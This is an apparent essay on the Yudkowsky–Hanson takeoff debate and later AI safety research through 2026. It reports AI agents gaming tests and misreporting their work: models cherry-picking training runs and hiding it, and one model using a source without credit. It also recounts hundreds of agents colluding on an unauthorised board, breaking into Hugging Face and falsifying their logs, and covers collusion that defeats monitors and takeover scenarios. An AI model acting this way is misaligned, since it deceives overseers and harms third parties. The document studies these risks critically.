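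The last two rows are harder to judge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could discard human knowledge. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to be able to do this. General systems such as GPT-4, however, learned from a large share of everything people have written. On insights, 1a3orn sided with Hanson about how much work progress takes and with Yudkowsky about whether the resulting design would be simple. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted that simple designs would work across many subjects, but 1a3orn could not find the prediction in the book.

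1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but Yudkowsky believes the reverse. Some readers agreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that Hanson's view left no room for deep learning because Hanson had expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill. Another reader thought that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may never have been a real prediction.

Cyc and brain emulation have little bearing on whether one project can outrun the others, but sharing, transfer and computing power all affect it. On those three, Hanson's view fit the fifteen years after the debate better, even allowing for the objections.

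### The frontier at the end of 2026

No single project has pulled far ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first on an index of general ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model were close behind, with 166 points each. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The actual lead may be larger than these scores suggest, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

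Computing power is much more concentrated. Bogaart and her co-authors estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The new capacity that companies install each quarter doubles every nine months. A newcomer with a good idea but no money could not train a leading model, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky expected.

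His 2013 report also listed the conditions he associated with each kind of takeoff, and today's conditions match neither list. Designs have converged and followers catch up quickly, as in his description of a broad takeoff, but he also described a very large number of projects, and only a few companies compete at the frontier. Those companies now keep much of their research secret, which he listed as a condition for a local takeoff. Neither man described a world where a few very rich companies stay within months of one another.

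### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that engineers increasingly let them write the tests and check the code as well. He also charted how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026.

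These figures do not show how much faster research is going. The best estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

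Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra's estimate is that methods are improving about two to three times as fast as before.
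2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, output grows with the square root of each. To find methods two to three times as fast with the same computers, researchers must get through four to nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so even holding the new pace requires more help over time. Cotra therefore put the present speed-up of researchers at about tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

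If better models speed up the researchers further, progress should accelerate again, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. He had argued for years that takeoff would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected.

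The second step also gives a reason for doubt, because if experiments matter as much as labour and companies do not get more computers, making researchers a hundred times faster makes discovery only ten times faster. One doubling cannot show whether Yudkowsky's *k* is above 1, since a process can double and then level off.

METR's figures also bear on Hanson's question. Across all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. If Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, this could be the beginning of a local takeoff. But METR suggested two more mundane explanations: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'.

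### Epoch AI's test of invention

A fully self-improving AI would have to invent new methods as well as write code. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this ability in October 2026. Epoch AI chose a recently published training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that technique, 3,000 hours each on a specialised chip. The models had no internet access and had to find their own method that improved on a strong starting point.

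Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower. At equal training times, and counting only what the rules allowed, Sol achieved 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score best. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

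Two newer models had probably learned the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so both having an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported a similar result from July. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected what the agents wrote. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable and were bad at abandoning dead ends.

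These tests are compatible with METR's estimate because they measured whether AI can replace a researcher, while METR estimated how much AI helps the researchers Anthropic already has. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go ten times faster but still depend on people. That dependence is an obstacle to the takeoff Yudkowsky described, though it may not last. Epoch tried to reproduce only one invention, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

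### The case for a takeoff still to come

Yudkowsky's supporters can accept almost everything above. His prediction was about what happens once an AI can improve itself without people, and none can do that yet. Fermi's pile gave little sign of danger through its first 56 layers of uranium, but it would have become self-sustaining at the 57th without rods that absorb neutrons. On this view, the AI race has been even in the past few years because people do the research, publish much of it and change employers, while a laboratory whose AIs do the research can keep everything they discover. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so at least one leading company already thinks it has something to protect.

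The decisive system might also differ from today's models. A human brain learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts, which means that much more efficient ways of learning must be possible. Yudkowsky has attributed the enormous computing bills of recent years to the limits of human researchers, which cleverer AI researchers might not share. If one company's AI found such a method, the company could run it immediately in existing data centres, so the round of improvement would be short and the jump in ability could be large. In 2008 the discoverer would have had to find the hardware first. The growth of computing power since then counts against Yudkowsky's old prediction, but it makes this version of his scenario more dangerous.

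I find no good reply that rules this out, but two considerations make it less likely.

Judging by the scores of frontier models, a company whose AIs can do research alone will probably have rivals whose AIs can nearly do it. Researchers also still have to test a new method in training runs, which take time even in the largest data centres. Another weakness of the argument is that its supporters can repeat it after any number of uneventful years, unless they say in advance what would change their minds.

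### What would count against each side

Hanson's view would look doubtful if one company's lead grew over several generations of models and its rivals could not close the gap by hiring, copying or spending. Public rankings could miss such a lead, so the best evidence would come from assessments like METR's, carried out at several laboratories at once. If they showed research at one company accelerating year after year while the others kept their old pace, improvements would no longer be spreading as Hanson expected. A single discovery that let a small team overtake the large companies would be even stronger evidence against his view.

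Evidence against Yudkowsky would have to come from after AI starts doing nearly all the research without people. If AI passed tests like Epoch's on many inventions, with honest write-ups, that would suggest this point was near. If several laboratories then ran automated research for more than two years, the longest takeoff he allowed for in 2008, and stayed within months of one another, his claim that improvements remain local would have failed. If progress at all of them fell back towards its earlier pace despite far more machine labour, that would suggest a *k* below 1, and Hanson's rapid but widely shared growth would not have arrived either.

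## What would keep people safe in a world of many AIs?

Even if many AIs advance together, as Hanson expected, people will still have to live among machines that are smarter than they are and have different goals. Some early critics thought people should rely on what already protects them from one another, above all law, property rights and secure computers.

### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that two groups were worrying about the wrong thing when they considered future robots. Most of his undergraduates wanted weak robots that would be stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. About two dozen experts, at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, mostly agreed that robots must have the right values.

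He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They wouldn't look for a nation of short, sickly people, or choose one by how its people answered a survey about values. They would want demand for their skills, cheap goods and little danger of robbery or murder. If they were choosing a place to retire, they would care less about demand for their skills but just as much about safety.

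Hanson thought people should want able, law-abiding robots to trade with, as long as the robots are not vastly more capable than people. Later, when humans have few skills worth buying, he expected them to live off their property like pensioners. If robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, human savings should still buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he traced the fear of robots with different values to an ancient fear of strangers. He argued that trade, contracts, law and treaties have since allowed strangers to live in peace, and that others only need to be similar enough to us to use them.

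One reader objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other good values. So Hanson's proposal is an alternative to giving AIs good values only if it also works on AIs that obey the law because breaking it would leave them worse off.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, objected in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that trade is a poor substitute for goodwill. She compared what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if it wanted above all to please them. Friendly AI was supposed to provide something like that goodwill. Hanson's proposal offers people less, but it doesn't require anyone to define human values in code.

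### Why much stronger agents might obey

Hanson gave little explanation of why robots far more powerful than humans would respect human property. Grace tried to supply one in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*. A single AI dealing with a single human would gain from killing him once it could put his resources to much better use. In Grace's account, law changes this by committing a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. This protects the weak unless a group holding most of the power changes sides together.

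She gave two reasons why a majority would find it hard to rob a minority, and neither depends on human kindness. First, a plotter has to recruit most of the powerful agents without any of them reporting the plot, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. Second, robbing one minority makes it easier to rob the next, which may include some of today's robbers.

Suppose that 99 AIs and humanity as a whole each own 1 per cent of the world's wealth. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. An AI should refuse to join if doing so raises its own chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. But if every AI is sure that the robbery will stop at humans, each can take the extra 1 per cent without that risk.

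For this reason, Grace thought an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs would be dangerous. She recommended many different kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, friendship and trade between humans and AIs, and one legal system for all of them. She admitted that compassion and conformity may partly explain why human law is stable, and that AIs might have less of both. The line she feared already exists in law, because AIs have no legal rights of their own. Since they cannot own property, they have nothing to lose if property rights collapse.

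Powerful agents might also change the law instead of breaking it. In a 2012 discussion on *LessWrong*, a lawyer called legislators the law's "backdoors", because the US Congress can override almost any rule made by judges. Another participant pointed out that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong, and suggested civilian control of the armed forces as a better comparison. Soldiers in developed countries now seldom overthrow their governments, which this participant attributed more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. If so, law is less separate from values than Hanson suggests, since it holds partly because the people with the weapons believe they should obey it.

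### Szabo's security proposal

The discussion was about a proposal by Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who put forward the idea of self-executing "smart contracts" in the 1990s. Szabo thought that talk of an AI's goals was too vague and that the useful questions were about computer security, especially the security of property rights. He took encryption as his model. If some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, no machine can break a cipher based on them, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. He hoped computers could become equally secure against malicious software.

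Wei Dai had once thought much the same. He had written Crypto++, a popular free encryption library, partly to help protect the world against hostile intelligences. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Even specialised security programs had contained mistakes that let attackers into the computers running them. The second was that no one can define secure property without referring to goals. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI uses a convincing but false argument to persuade him to adopt its goals. Or suppose the AI alters one of his robot servants so that it works for the AI while believing it still serves him. Nobody has broken into the fortress, but the man has lost control of what he owns. Explaining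 what went wrong requires saying what he and the robot were supposed to want, and Dai concluded that solving security in full was not very different from solving friendliness.

AI now makes it much easier to prove that software is free of certain faults, which somewhat weakens Dai's first reason. His second reason has not weakened, because a proof about code does not stop anyone from deceiving the person who uses it.

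Szabo replied that law was the other important subject. He described it as the work of millions of people over more than a thousand years, tested every day on people with different values. He thought no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it. He also suggested studying postconditions, statements that must be true after a program runs. Other software could ignore the output of any program that violated its postconditions. This would be useful, but a postcondition is a kind of specification, so it can leave out something important, as the water tank's specification did.

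### Losing by legal means

Law and security offer little protection if people lose their influence without anyone committing a crime. Nick Bostrom considered this in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on multipolar worlds, where many AIs and their owners hold power and none dominates. He compared human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because using machines had become cheaper than feeding horses. Unlike horses, people own capital, and in a vastly richer economy even a small share of it could support everyone. So far this is close to Hanson's picture of retirement.

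Digital workers can be copied, and Bostrom thought that copying might push wages down to the cost of running one more worker. Competition would then favour minds that gave up everything unprofitable, perhaps including consciousness. He called the result a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues recall in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He also doubted that a multipolar world would last, because one power might later defeat the others or they might unite by treaty.

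Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. The social conditions they considered hazardous included development races, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement. They sorted research by how many people and how many AIs are involved, from one person instructing one AI to many people instructing many AIs, and questioned whether solving the first case would be enough. Their 29 research directions include ways for several parties to share control of a system and ways to keep groups of interacting AIs in stable patterns that humans can live with. This work grew mainly out of MIRI's side of the debate. Critch had worked there, and the report draws on Yudkowsky and Bostrom and reviews MIRI's technical agenda.

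Kulveit and colleagues describe the mechanism in the most detail. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 per cent of its output goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want, even where elections and consumer choice work badly. If AIs take over the work, that need disappears. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and they already tend to be less responsive to them.

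In this account, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks, companies and countries that keep relying on people instead of AI fall behind, and those that gain economic power use it to influence politics and culture. Laws may become so complicated that nobody can understand them without an AI. The state could respond by taxing AI companies and supporting everyone else, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

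This is a serious problem for Hanson's pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence that owners of old wealth lose influence than that they become poor, and Hanson had promised people only comfort. But pensioners without influence have to hope that those who have it will keep respecting their property.

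Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, such as by tracking AI's share of the economy and the complexity of new laws. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a large assumption, since a society in serious trouble might stop paying for new data centres.

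Hanson influenced this line of research. Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2016 book about an economy of uploaded human minds and his later essays on how cultures can drift in harmful directions. They use him as a source on the dangers of competition, but they expect the protection he recommended in 2009 to weaken.

### Agents that are safe only when alone

A separate line of research concerns how AIs behave towards one another. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out its programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They wanted to prevent agents with partly shared interests from failing to reach an outcome they would all prefer. They proposed making AIs better at understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. These ideas come mainly from game theory and research on multi-agent systems, and owe little to the blog debates of 2008. But the paper also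 lists exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides. Hanson's critics saw the same danger, that AIs that are very good at cooperating could cooperate against people.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the possible failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could all have accepted. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Several small experiments illustrate how testing each system separately can mislead:

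- Two models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American rule of moving to the right, and the other an Indian rule of moving to the left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this special training.
- A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time at producing insecure computer code. When the task was split between them, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.
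- A model that had read documents about manipulating AI graders wrote film reviews for a score. It tried to manipulate the grader in 4 per cent of cases when told that the grader was an AI, and never when told that it was a person.

The models were already old in 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The second result matters more than its exact numbers because it shows that two systems can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe when used together.

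Hammond and colleagues also warn that many safety methods use one AI to check another, and that these fail if the two collude. They recommend testing agents in groups, designing secure ways for them to communicate, and developing ways to detect collusion, which researchers took up in *Colosseum* (2026). They name David Manheim's 2019 work on multi-agent failures as the closest forerunner of their report, and cooperative AI as the closest field. So this research seems to have arisen separately from the early critics' work.

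### A market with rules

The later proposal most like Hanson's and Szabo's comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of many agents, none of them generally intelligent. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might have a second search the news, a third read company accounts and a fourth do the calculations. If such a network could do most intellectual work, it would be an AGI that no company had decided to build, and people might not notice it at first.

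One proposal is to control a network of AI agents through the market in which they trade. Each agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner, permissions that limit what it can do, and a reputation to lose. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something unusual happened. The other defences are safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation with liability and insurance. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), explains that by default these markets grow up unplanned, with nothing to separate them from the human economy.

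One rule requires an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on a risky task. A smart contract, the device Szabo proposed, seizes the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. If the overseer catches one offence in ten, the bond has to be more than ten times what the agent could gain by cheating. This could work for ordinary fraud, but no bond is large enough to deter a group of agents that could take over both the market and the overseer.

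Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger. Someone has to run the registry, the monitors and the circuit breakers, and whoever captures these controls, whether people or agents, could turn them against everyone else. The lawyer's complaint about backdoors applies here too. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because overseers can see messages and payments between agents more easily than the workings of a single mind.

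They credit this picture to work on cooperative AI and to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superhuman abilities would more likely come from many specialised AI services than from one agent. They also cite a 2019 paper that Goertzel co-wrote. Their economic argument, that useful knowledge is scattered and specialists are often cheaper, is much like Hanson's in 2008, but they seem to have reached it by another route.

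### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents did cooperate against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

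About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

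The agents divided the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. By working together, they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

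The agents that joined the attack knew it was outside their task. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. A reader of the *LessWrong* version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The exact numbers may be slightly wrong, but the cooperation is not in doubt.

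### What tests of one AI at a time would miss

A developer that tests agents one at a time can easily miss behaviour that is rare but spreads. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board of this kind. A test of 100 separate agents has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the developer then runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one sets up a board is about 86 per cent, and the others only have to find it. The developer would also underestimate what the agents can do together, because this group could do more than any of its members.

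Even so, each of the 700 agents took part in something it recognised as outside its task. The bad result was therefore not an accident among well-behaved agents, and making individual agents more trustworthy would have helped. A developer could test for this by showing one agent a staged message board that invites it to cheat. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an agent with good goals would have refused. But a proof that an agent keeps its goals would not have been enough, because an agent that only wanted to pass its test could have joined the attack for that reason, without its goal ever changing.

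The attack counts against part of Grace's argument. She expected plots to fail because any recruit might report them, yet hundreds of agents joined this one. These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate because they faced similar tasks and the same scoring system, and many were copies of the same model. Agents that work for rival companies would have more to gain by reporting one another. But only a few companies make the leading models, so a world with millions of AIs might contain only a handful of independent parties. Grace had noted that three agents with half the world's power could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could.

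Tomašev and colleagues want to keep agents in controlled environments, but OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed. The incident does more to support the researchers' proposal to monitor the whole network, because 70,000 messages between agents that should have sent none would be an obvious warning to anyone watching the connections. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants investigators of such incidents to check whether copies of a model colluded.

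## Must human values be written into an AI, or can it learn them?

If each AI has to be trustworthy, someone has to give it good values. Goertzel doubted that anyone could state human values precisely enough for a proof, and Hibbard had already proposed in 2001 that machines should learn them from examples. Yudkowsky replied with a story about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Critics and defenders of the Singularity Institute argued about that story for years.

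### The smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling AI with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He wanted machines to love all humans instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines, which would find human happiness rewarding and unhappiness punishing. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and helps most where the need is greatest.

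In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. A neural network trained to recognise smiling faces might also classify a tiny smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that used the network as its values might then cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky compared this with a story, possibly a legend, about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

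In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do. He also said that in 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired design with one in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like and is rewarded when people agree with it. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) added that Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

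Yudkowsky replied the next day that an AI does not read its code and hand it back if there is a mistake, because the AI "*is* the code". He added that even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned about the weather from the Army's photographs. A young AI cannot make microscopic smiley faces, so its trainers never get a chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for little against the enormous number of smiles.

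In a second reply, on 12 June, Yudkowsky separated telling things apart from classifying them. Any AI can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the two pictures contain different pixels. Sorting them into the categories people had in mind is harder. In his example, the trainers label three human smiles as good and twelve other things, mostly dogs and cats, as bad. The AI later meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen training examples, but they classify the three smiley faces differently. Nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the trainers meant. The training labels are compatible with all 2^18, or 262,144, ways of sorting the new things into good and bad, so the learner needs assumptions of its own to choose among them.

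Hibbard answered on 15 June that people constantly rely on classifying things the same way. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to do the same if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans, and that nobody thinks a tiny smiley face is a human. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine rewarded this way might build tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard was right that a capable learner would know the difference. But trainers can only reward signs of agreement, and an AI may find other ways to produce them. Hibbard's 2004 design made the AI's idea of happiness easier to correct, but it still needed a signal the AI could not fake.

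### Could a brilliant machine be so stupid?

Loosemore extended Hibbard's objection to a class of stories. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) is named after an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore pointed out that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning was fallible, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that this was not what they meant, it should suspect it had made a mistake. An AI that ignored them would be following what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which contradicts what it knows about itself.

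He blamed these stories on an old-fashioned picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximises a utility function. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, thousands of constraints would count against an absurd plan, and no single badly worded goal could override them. He classed the world's roughly seven billion human beings as general intelligences of this second kind, and said that no working example of the first kind existed.

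Yudkowsky had considered code that makes an AI check its plans with the programmers, but he warned that an AI told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check first would rewire anyone before asking. This is a good question if the AI treats asking as a rule about what it may do, but if it treats the programmers' approval as a quantity to increase, rewiring them is an effective way to do that.

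A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, found the main gap in Loosemore's argument. An AI can accept that any of its factual beliefs may be wrong and still have no doubts about its goal, because a goal is not a claim that could be false. If the Maverick Nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample, learning that the programmers wanted something else gives it a new fact about them but no reason to stop.

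Loosemore was largely right about what kind of machine would succeed. Today's leading AIs are neural networks with billions of internal numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, and nobody has written a utility function into them. But his seven billion examples count against his conclusion, because people often understand what someone wants from them and do something else.

### Understanding without caring

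Steinhardt and Amodei also found the smiling faces implausible when they met Yudkowsky in October 2013. Yudkowsky described an AI that at first can make people smile only by making them happy, but later can produce smiles directly. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that the programmers had watched it make people happy 10,000 times and misunderstood its goal.

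He worried more about errors in an AI's values than errors in its beliefs, because "reality bites back" only against false beliefs. If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can find the fault. An AI that values smiles instead of happiness still predicts accurately, because it expects its actions to produce smiles and they do. If a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, nothing it observes will reveal the change as a mistake, even though the other nine-tenths is intact.

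Steinhardt suggested giving the AI the goal of doing whatever people want. It would then have to find out what that is, and evidence could correct its mistakes about values like any others. Yudkowsky accepted this in principle, but said someone would have to program that goal explicitly. He expected a tenth of the work to be getting the goal right and nine-tenths to be making sure it kept working as the AI improved itself.

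People can also correct an AI by noticing bad behaviour and retraining the system. They can fix errors in its values as long as they can recognise the errors and still have the power to intervene. How much experiments on weaker systems can reveal is a separate dispute.

Steinhardt and Amodei expected an AI to form human moral concepts whether or not anyone wrote them in, because it would need them to predict what people do. Steinhardt thought a person's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts an AI used for this, though nothing would automatically connect that concept to its actions. Yudkowsky expected the concept an AI naturally formed to be "whatever makes people say yes", which includes every way of fooling them. His example was that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. An AI trying to manipulate people would need to account for this, but it would have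 no reason to work out what they would want without this quirk.

They therefore agreed that understanding people would not be enough to make an AI care about them. They still disagreed about whether ordinary AI development would find a way to get from understanding to caring. Steinhardt thought companies would have to learn to specify complicated goals without writing them by hand, and mentioned systems that infer a driver's goals from their driving. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone. Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years.

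### Teaching an AI instead of programming it

Goertzel thought the institute's arguments dealt with the wrong kind of mind. Nobody was proposing to build a mind picked at random, which the institute's supporters often pointed out would almost certainly be unfriendly. Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes him as wanting to build an AI with a roughly human-like design and goals that looked friendly, then "raise this AGI mind in a caring way and integrate it into society". The AI would learn what people value by living with them, much as a child does.

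Sotala conceded that Goertzel had a valid complaint but argued that even a carefully raised AI would probably turn out unfriendly. People's behaviour does not fully determine the concepts behind it, so an AI without human instincts would probably learn slightly different concepts and might exploit the differences. Its trainers could not easily check for this, because its concepts would be hard to read. He also compared an AI's goals with hunger. People still feel hungry after learning why hunger evolved, and an AI would not drop a goal just because it learned that its makers had meant something else.

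One of Sotala's readers objected that Google Maps takes people to the restaurant they mean without understanding what a restaurant is. This shows that a machine can be useful without human concepts, but route-finding gives it little opportunity to exploit the differences between its concepts and human ones. Goertzel's comparison is also incomplete, because children are born with dispositions that help them learn morality from their parents, and he would have had to build something similar into the machine.

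Paul Christiano made a more exact proposal in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). His agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An ordinary goal-directed agent instead takes the action that leads to the best outcome according to its goal. If Christiano's agent expects the overseer to object to building a machine that makes smiley faces, it won't start building one, even if it doesn't know why the overseer would object. The designers don't have to define happiness, and a mistake about one action doesn't permanently commit the agent to a bad goal.

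The proposal depends on an overseer who can recognise a bad action, which gets harder as the agent becomes cleverer than the overseer. Christiano suggested that the overseer could use the agent's own help to judge its actions. An agent that predicts ratings badly could still do harm, and one trained on hasty ratings may learn to take actions that only look good.

### Learning from human preferences

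Three years later Christiano helped to turn the general idea into a practical method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them a score. Legg and Amodei were among the co-authors. The method uses two neural networks. One decides what to do, and the other predicts how much people will like it. Three processes run at the same time:

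1. The agent acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the second network predicts.
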